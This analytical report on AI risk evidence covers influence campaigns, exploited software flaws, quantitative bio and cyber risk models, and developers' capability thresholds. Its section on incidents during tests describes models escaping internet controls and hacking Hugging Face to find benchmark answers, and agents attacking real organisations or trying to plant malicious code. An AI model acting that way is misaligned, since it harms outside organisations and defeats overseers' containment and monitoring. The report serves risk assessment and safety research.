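Developers also report on people who use their models for covert propaganda. They rate how far a campaign spread on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (a single community on one platform) to 6. The table draws on Anthropic's September report and two OpenAI reports, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

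| Campaign | Reported by | Rating | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts about American data centres and tariffs | OpenAI | 1 | Little or no visible engagement |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Anthropic | 2 | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most with little engagement |
| About 1,000 fake accounts aimed mainly at Malaysia | Anthropic | 2 | No evidence of spread to real communities |
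| Posts linked to Rybar, a Russian network | OpenAI | 3 | In one batch, from 57 to more than 150,000 views per post |
| Articles defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina | OpenAI | 4 | Some appeared on Argentine news sites |
| Pro-Russian material in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | 4 | Daily radio broadcasts |

The scale measures where material appeared, not whether it changed anyone's mind. The Argentine campaign scored 4 because news sites published some of its articles, although its typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions.

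The Rybar posts come unusually close to a controlled comparison because a user generated seven posts with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts on X. The account behind the most-viewed post had more than 600,000 followers, and the one behind the least-viewed had 827. The first account had about 700 times as many followers, and its post got about 2,600 times as many views. Six posts are too few to separate the causes, but the number of followers probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic likewise found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material. Both findings are consistent with the argument that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

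The low ratings may partly reflect early intervention, since Anthropic often sees a campaign while people are still building it. Developers can also miss most of a campaign. In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, from which OpenAI inferred that the operation had gone ahead without its model. The wider effort seemed to involve at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the operators ran themselves.

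### How many software flaws attackers use

By mid-November, more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws. A forecast published in July in APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) was for about 66,000 in the whole year, even after the forecasters had raised it by 46%.

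If the number of recorded flaws doubles while the share exploited stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles: 1.4% of 50,000 is 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. A steady share would also mean that the newly recorded flaws are about as useful to attackers as the old ones. If AI were mostly finding trivial flaws, the share should fall.

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws newly known to have been exploited in the first half of 2026. That was equal to 1.4% of the flaws published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. VulnCheck had added 884 exploited flaws to its list in all of 2025, an average of 442 per half-year, so the number rose by only about 12%. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in the two previous years (VulnCheck, 2026). Up to June, then, AI had added many more flaws to the databases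 than to the set that attackers used.

The November figure could mean that this has changed. If attackers had still exploited 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, the total would be about 1,400. Subtracting the 495 from the first half leaves about 900 in four and a half months, or 200 a month, compared with about 83 a month before. Exploitation would then have risen steeply even though the percentage stayed flat. But the 1.4% may be the half-year figure carried forward, in which case the rise could be much smaller.

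Attackers don't seem to favour the flaws that AI finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3%. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be between about 0.8% and 2.2%. The count also omits most of what AI finds. Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings, but VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) traced only 126 published records to them.

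These statistics include only confirmed exploitation, and they don't show whether the attackers used AI. They also count flaws rather than victims, and one flaw can let attackers into thousands of organisations. Tenable (2026), summarising a report by Verizon, reports that 31% of data breaches began with a software flaw, and that the median time organisations took to fix flaws rose from 32 days to 43. Even if attackers exploited no more flaws than before, they would have more time to exploit each one.

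### When the tests cause the incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed that models had acted against real organisations or people during hacking tests, the kind of harm from testing that Shevlane and colleagues had warned about.

The largest incident began when OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to ExploitGym. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data. Most of the models already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

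OpenAI missed early signs before Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. One OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related problem in early July did not understand how serious it was. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. As part of its response, Hugging Face ran a Chinese model on its own servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

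OpenAI has since isolated its test systems more strictly and paused some training. It now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident.

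Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. This happened because an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

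Anthropic first blamed mainly the faulty setup, because the prompts had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. After further experiments, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed the worst case with clearer signs that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

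AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July and became public in August. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI has found no resulting harm. The unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between the models is less certain than these counts suggest, because some agents picked up material that earlier ones had left behind.

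AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so this was not an escape. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had already gone on for three days. It now requires testers to justify internet access, and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

Very hard or impossible tasks seem to have contributed to both the OpenAI and AISI incidents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another during the incident. A model that can't succeed within the rules has more incentive to break them. AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved even when the task was solvable, so better tasks would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

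A model may be more dangerous during its tests than after release, because testers switch off safeguards and sometimes allow internet access. Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but less realistic, so a low score becomes harder to interpret. Outside testing adds places where something can go wrong. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in one partner's environments. The British security think tank RUSI (2026) examines the security risks of giving outside evaluators access to models. Live monitoring seems the best of the new measures because it can limit damage without making the task less realistic.

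### Quiet years and single incidents

No AI model is known to have contributed to harm on the scale that Shevlane and colleagues called extreme, but a few years without such harm are weak evidence that models lack dangerous capabilities. The rule for tests with no successes also applies here: dividing 3 by the number of years without a catastrophe gives an upper limit on the yearly rate, at 95% confidence. GPT-4 came out almost four years ago, so the record rules out only a rate above about 0.8 catastrophes a year. Today's models are also very different from GPT-4. For a model that has been in use for six months, the same calculation rules out only a rate above six a year.

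The absence of a catastrophe so far could have several causes. Few people want to kill thousands, and those who do still face practical obstacles that a model can't remove. Safeguards may also be working. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, between December 2025 and August 2026, but the safeguards may have stopped attackers, attackers may have been content with weaker models, or Anthropic may have missed some cases. The record is still evidence against the strongest claims about the risk. If any malicious person with a chatbot could easily cause a catastrophe, one of the hundreds of millions of weekly users probably would have done so.

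Claims that a behaviour has not yet been seen can also go out of date quickly. In December 2025, the UK government announced that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later, AISI was dealing with its own incident.

People can also read too much into one dramatic event. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts saw it as a wake-up call. The incident proves that models can find unknown flaws in real systems and combine them into an attack. Anthropic's incidents prove much less about hacking skill because the models used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. They are better evidence of what models will do and of how poorly some organisations defend themselves.

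Neither case shows how often a released model would do the same. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Even a rare behaviour can still matter at ChatGPT's scale.

Researchers can recreate an incident in a simulation and run it many times to measure how often a model acts harmfully. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The rate depends heavily on the situation researchers recreate. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's test, but in AISI's simulations, published in September, it carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

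## Expert forecasts and numerical risk estimates

To convert a model's score of 61% on a virology test into the chance of an epidemic, someone has to estimate how many people could use the model's help, how many of them would try to cause harm, how often they would succeed, and how much damage each success would do. No AI-enabled catastrophe has happened yet, so most of these figures come from expert judgement.

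### From a test score to expected harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, criticise developers for setting thresholds for capabilities, which are only a source of risk. The team, from the research organisation SaferAI, proposes estimating the risk itself:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

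An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose 100 people have the skill and resources for an attack, 1% of them try in any year, and 0.5% of the attempts succeed:

100 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.005 successes a year

A rate of 0.005 successes a year is one every 200 years on average. If a model makes success five times as likely, the rate rises to 0.025 a year, or one every 40 years. If each success killed 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 500 a year to 2,500.

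Now suppose analysts think the number of capable people is between 50 and 200 and the chance of success is between 0.25% and 1%, but the share who try could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Varying either of the first two inputs alone moves the original result to between 0.0025 and 0.01. Varying only the share who try moves it to between 0.0005 and 0.05, a hundredfold range. If the inputs are independent, that share accounts for about 85% of the variance on a logarithmic scale. A better biology test would barely reduce the uncertainty, because it measures what a model can do and not how many people would try to kill.

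The relative increase is easier to estimate. If a model makes each attempt five times as likely to succeed, the total rises fivefold whether 0.1% or 10% of people try, provided the other inputs stay the same. But if the model also makes the attack look more feasible and twice as many people try, the total rises tenfold.

### A model of biological attacks

Righetti (2025) used real evidence to build a model of this kind for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The model covers one threat, an individual or very small group making a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti drew on past cases, interviews and forecasts to estimate how many people there are of each type, how many could make the virus, how many would avoid being stopped, and how many would try. The last two inputs are the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic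 and the number of deaths if it does.

In the main scenario, a trial finds that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus. AI also helps them write a satisfactory attack plan, and nobody adds new safeguards.

| Righetti's estimates | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
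| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus, before AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Able to make the virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Capable people who would try each year, before AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Capable people who would try each year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

With AI, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1% (0.15% to 13%). The number of people able to carry out an attack grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold because most of the additional people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try. The estimates imply that biologists with PhDs account for roughly three quarters of the risk before AI, while graduates account for roughly three fifths of the risk with AI.

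Much of the increase depends on ability and willingness rising together. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises, to one in a million. If both rise to those levels, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

Righetti's headline figures are 2,000 expected deaths a year before AI and 14,000 with it. The 2,000 is the median of simulations whose 90% range runs from 146 to 35,000. Weighing the cost of safeguards against the lives they would save requires the mean, which is much higher than the median in such a skewed distribution. If the distribution is roughly log-normal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the mean is about four times the median, or 8,000 deaths a year before AI.

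The widest uncertainties are how many biologists with PhDs would want to start an epidemic and how many people it would kill, and capability tests measure neither. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave similar medians, 0.1% before AI and 0.6% with it. Their agreement is weak confirmation because they had read Righetti's draft first, and some of their ranges for individual inputs did not overlap.

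### What forecasters expected and what happened

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed a larger panel of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The panel estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change in 13 scenarios in which AI reached particular abilities.

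The median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.3%, or about one every 330 years. That estimate rose to 1.5%, or about one every 67 years, if AI matched a top team of virologists on the VCT, a virology test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The experts also thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to bypass refusals, and companies that make synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine tenths of the increase. But that estimate depends on the weights staying private, and open-weight models are only months behind the frontier in hacking. If the gap is similar in biology, much more of the reduction would have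 to come from screening DNA orders.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but it did so within months of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 and found in April 2025 that it matched the virologists.

Taken literally, their answers implied that the risk for 2028 was now 1.5%. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 superforecasters and specialists several months later, their median for a similar disaster in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two panels were different, so the comparison is rough. One plausible explanation is that the earlier forecasters had assumed a model that could beat virologists would be much more useful to an attacker than o3 turned out to be. If so, their 1.5% estimate reflected that assumption as well as the test score.

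The later panel, by contrast, overestimated how often novices with AI would succeed at laboratory work in the Active Site trial. The actual success rate was 5.2%, while the median forecast was 40% among virologists and 16% among superforecasters. The groups were too small to show that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of virology. After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median estimate fell to 0.2%.

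Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory, so adjusting all their estimates in one direction would not correct them. Their estimates also varied widely. Before the trial results came out, a quarter of the panel put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference that the median does not show.

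### Numerical models of cyber risk

Cyber attacks are frequent, so analysts have more data on them, although attackers publish little and victims often don't disclose them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an early pilot, noted that no cyber test linked particular scores to concrete threats, such as a model carrying out a ransomware attack on its own.

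Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to link AI models' test performance to the risk from nine kinds of attack, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. They first estimated the number of attackers and attempts, the success rate and the damage without AI. They then estimated how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two tests, one made of hacking puzzles and the other of real software flaws.

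The researchers combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities that feed into it. They drew random values from the network many times to get a range for the yearly damage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using similar networks to decide when a model's cyber risk is too high.

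Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each had to provide about 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them, a process that takes weeks or months. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 increased expected damage. A model that could solve every task in both tests would increase it further. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI attracting more attackers, and in others mainly from AI making attacks more successful or more damaging. Models have since saturated OpenAI's own hacking puzzles, so the estimates for a model that solves every task are probably more relevant now.

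For the ransomware scenario, the human experts predicted a much bigger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities, but the simulated experts gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the researchers calculated the average from a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b:

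average = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

If the most likely damage is $1 million and the range is $0 to $20 million, the expected damage is $4 million. If another estimator keeps the same most likely value but gives a range of $0.5 million to $2 million, the expected damage falls to about $1.1 million. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, so expected damage could fall even where they saw little change in the attack. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

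GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* covers a narrower threat: malware that spreads by itself and destroys data. It identifies the main obstacle for attackers as building a rare kind of exploit that works without any action by the victim. In a small pilot survey, experts and forecasters estimated how the risk would change if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build one. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The survey was too small to give reliable totals, but the analysis identifies a specific ability that developers can test for.

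Multiplying separate inputs also leaves out how they affect one another. A profitable attack draws imitators, and heavy losses push companies to improve their defences, so the number of attackers and their chance of success may both change after the first big incident.

### Surveys behind test thresholds and predictions about the first attack

OpenAI asks experts what score on a test should count as a warning. For two biological design tests that it has since retired, it surveyed 20 independent experts and combined their answers with its own specialists' judgement. It set the threshold for designing DNA sequences at a 90% win rate against a free program. The threshold was this high because anyone can already use the program, so a model that beat it only slightly more than half the time would add little.

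OpenAI drew on a survey of 14 experts to set the thresholds for the three newest tests. None of these thresholds corresponds to a stated probability of harm, and the company reports each one as a single number, without showing how far the experts disagreed. If a threshold were the median answer of 14 randomly chosen experts, a rough 95% interval would run from the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest, which could be a wide range. This uncertainty made little difference for GPT-6 Astra, which fell well short of all three thresholds, but it would matter much more for a model that scored 0.58 on a test with a threshold of 0.60.

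Other forecasts concern how a disaster might happen. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur, and two hypothetical scenarios.

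No one can check predictions about the first attack until it happens. Yearly probabilities are also hard to check, because one year without an epidemic barely helps to tell which of two estimates was better. The chance of no epidemic in 2028 is 99.7% if the true risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. Forecasts of nearer events, such as test scores and trial results, give much quicker feedback, and checking them has already revealed two large errors.

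### False precision and unstated estimates

Righetti's 90% interval around the 0.15% estimate covers a 70-fold range, but a busy official may forget the interval and treat the figure as a measurement. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts face a more basic problem, because they cannot list many of the possible catastrophes, let alone give them probabilities, and they tend to infer future risks only from past experience. The total across the scenarios they list can therefore leave out much of the risk, even if they estimate each one carefully.

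Defenders of numerical estimates reply that people who make decisions about AI already rely on estimates, even if unwritten, and that writing them down lets others challenge them. Suppose a developer rejects a safeguard that would cost $50 million a year and halve the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. If the developer weighs costs and damage equally, it is acting as if that chance is below 0.1%, because at 0.1% the safeguard would prevent an expected $50 million in damage a year.

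Murray and colleagues add that a prediction in words is harder to prove wrong than a numerical one. If a developer expects AI to increase cyber damage "significantly", almost any outcome will fit. A rating such as "low", which Anthropic uses for some risks, has the same problem. By contrast, a developer that predicts a tenfold increase in damage has a reason to revise its model if reported damage stays flat. Numerical estimates can also be compared with limits in other industries. US aviation rules, for example, require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Aviation engineers can estimate such rates from long records of how parts fail, but AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophes.

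The reply is a good reason to publish estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate enough to be the sole basis for a release decision. Righetti's interval for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the two ends could support very different decisions. The risk models are more useful for comparing threats and for finding which input experts disagree about, so that further research can focus on it.

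Some decisions can be made without a probability estimate. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, recalls a night in 2023 when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. He advised against alerting the president because his team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, and hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases. He wants similar triggers for AI, each with an action agreed in advance. One would be evidence that someone without advanced training had used AI to solve laboratory problems that previously needed an expert's judgement. With such a trigger, officials don't have to argue during a crisis about whether the risk is 0.3% or 1.5%, but whoever sets the trigger still has to judge how much danger to accept before acting.

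## How thresholds are written and disputed

Companies and governments use three kinds of threshold to decide when a model needs extra precautions. A computing threshold is an amount of computing power used in training, a capability threshold is a level of ability, and a risk threshold is a chance or amount of harm that the company or government will not accept.

Computing power is the easiest threshold measure to check, even before training begins, but it is a poor proxy for a model's abilities. Lawmakers can sensibly use it to choose which models to examine, but not to judge how dangerous those models are.

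A capability threshold is more closely tied to the danger, and developers can test for it, but it does not account for attackers or safeguards. If one company offers a model to everyone without filters and another gives an identical model only to 50 vetted laboratories, both models fall on the same side of any capability threshold, though the first release is far riskier.

A risk threshold would take all of this into account, but nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to apply one. If a government set the limit at a 1% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, for example, Righetti's estimates of the risk with AI would range from well below the limit to well above it.

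Most developers therefore rely on capability thresholds, and their senior staff then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Current wordings

The table paraphrases the thresholds of Anthropic (July 2026), OpenAI (April 2025, still in use in September 2026), Google DeepMind (April 2026) and Meta (the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*). "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for its current set of filters, access rules and security controls. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to use.

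| Threshold | What the model can do | What reaching it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | ASL-3 or stronger protections over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on early detection |
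| Anthropic, AI research | Replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or plausibly double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, full logging of internal AI development, alignment assessments, externally reviewed risk reports |
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse before release |
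| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to larger attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | As for biology, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI High, self-improvement | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | High-standard security |
| OpenAI Critical, all three categories | Help experts create highly dangerous new threats, break into many hardened systems unaided, or fully automate AI research | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
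| Google DeepMind critical, misuse | Help with weapons, cyber attacks or manipulation enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Safety case before outside release; security level 2+ |
| Google DeepMind critical, AI research | Substantially accelerate AI progress, or fully automate any of Google's AI research teams | Safety case before outside release or high-risk internal use; security level 3 or 4 |
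| Google DeepMind tracked | Create a material risk of significant but not severe weapons attacks, or have enough stealth that the company cannot rule out a loss of control | Assessment of the remaining risk, without a full safety case |
| Meta High | Contribute substantially, once released, to a scenario that leads to catastrophe | Release only after safeguards bring the risk down to Moderate |
| Meta Critical | Contribute substantially to such a scenario during development, or uniquely enable one after release in a way safeguards cannot fix | The same condition for release; development only if the risks are acceptable |

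Google DeepMind's security levels follow a five-level scale from RAND. Level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions.

Anthropic's threshold depends on the phrase "significantly help" and OpenAI's on "meaningful" assistance, and neither gives a number. Two careful people could disagree about whether the apparent gain in growing cells in the Active Site trial was meaningful help, and neither wording would settle the disagreement.

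Anthropic comes closest to a number in its threshold for AI research, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. In its illustration, training runs use three times as much computing power each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows ninefold. Fitting two such years into one gives 9 × 9, or 81-fold growth. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is a pace five times that of 2024, kept up for several months. At Anthropic's illustrative rate, a full year at that pace would give 9^5, or about 59,000-fold growth. The two companies measure from different starting points, but Anthropic's threshold is clearly much lower.

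The policies also differ in when they apply. The Critical levels in OpenAI's and Meta's policies both put conditions on further development. Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse only for release outside the company, although it protects the weights of dangerous models earlier. A company that develops a dangerous model and keeps it for its own staff would therefore face quite different obligations depending on which policy it followed.

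Meta says its thresholds assess risk before safeguards, but a model can be rated Critical partly because safeguards would not work. Better filters could therefore lower a model's rating without changing the model. Meta also promises to protect the weights of Critical models as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It does not attach this qualification to the less dangerous High level, which seems backwards.

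### What the law requires

When announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) cited California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act as rules that require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. These rules define which models they cover and which harms count, but largely leave developers to set the capability thresholds.

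The EU has the widest definition of harm. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale and significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the Code of Practice to show compliance also agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever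 is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

California's act has been in force since January 2026. Under its definition, a catastrophic risk must meet a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage and come from one of a short list of causes, which includes cyber attacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a framework and follow it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

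New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The law takes effect in January 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

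In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for the Californian and European rules, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers, and Tiers 2 and 3 for biological weapons and hacking closely match the High and Critical levels in the Preparedness Framework. This is surprising, because the legal definition of harm starts at about 50 deaths, while OpenAI's own starts at thousands. A model too weak to help anyone kill thousands might still help someone kill 60, so the lower threshold for harm should probably have led to a lower threshold for capability. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI has set no tiers and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

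### The baseline for comparison

Measuring how much a model helps requires a baseline, and developers choose different ones. OpenAI uses unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For its new weapons threshold, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI.

The objection to these baselines is that they are out of date. An attacker in late 2026 can already download a capable open-weight model, so withholding another model with similar abilities may prevent very little harm. On this view, developers should ask what a new model adds to what rivals have already released.

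Developers compare their models with others already available, but mostly after a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards. If so, it expects releasing its own model to add little risk. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if competitors protect similar models no better.

When companies judge a model's risk by comparing it with rivals' models, each can use the others to justify its own release. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 1%, and either of two equally capable models would raise it to 3%. If one company has released its model, the other can truthfully say that its own release adds no risk. If each expects the other to go first, both can make this argument before either model is released. The risk then triples without either company accepting responsibility for the increase.

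An old, fixed baseline avoids this because it counts the combined effect of all the models since that date, so it is better for deciding whether a model is dangerous. Rivals' models are relevant to deciding how to respond, provided the company admits it is relying on them. Anthropic has a reasonable rule for this. If it goes ahead mainly because others pose similar risks, it has to report the full risk as well as its own share, and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors.

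### Fixed lines or case-by-case argument

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, was built on "if-then" commitments, which required a listed set of safeguards to be in place if a model reached a certain level of ability. Such rules are attractive because staff cannot easily argue their way around them when a launch is due, and outsiders can see whether the company kept its word.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified. In 2026 it also stopped listing the safeguards that future models would need, and said instead that a developer should make a "strong argument" that certain kinds of people, such as small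 teams or state-backed groups, will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

The history of the tests supports part of this reasoning. Models saturated OpenAI's hacking puzzles within about a year, so a policy tied to those puzzles would now be useless. But someone has to judge whether an argument is adequate, and in most cases the company's own leaders do. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and says the best remedy would be to give outside bodies the power to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

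OpenAI faces a similar complaint. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, welcomes its clearer structure but objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. The review argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment without a required level of assurance.

Developers could combine the approaches by fixing the trigger but leaving the response open to debate. Panjabi's proposed triggers for AI work this way, and OpenAI's indicative thresholds partly do. When a model reaches a fixed score, the company has to stop and investigate, even if its experts then decide that the score was misleading.

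### Proving danger or ruling it out

A test often leaves it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold, so a policy needs a default for those cases. The company can proceed until someone shows that the model is dangerous, or it can add safeguards and keep them until someone shows that it isn't.

Google DeepMind uses both approaches. A model reaches its tracked level for stealth if the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. But a model reaches the first critical level for AI research only once it "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially. The effects would already have begun by then, so this threshold cannot give much warning.

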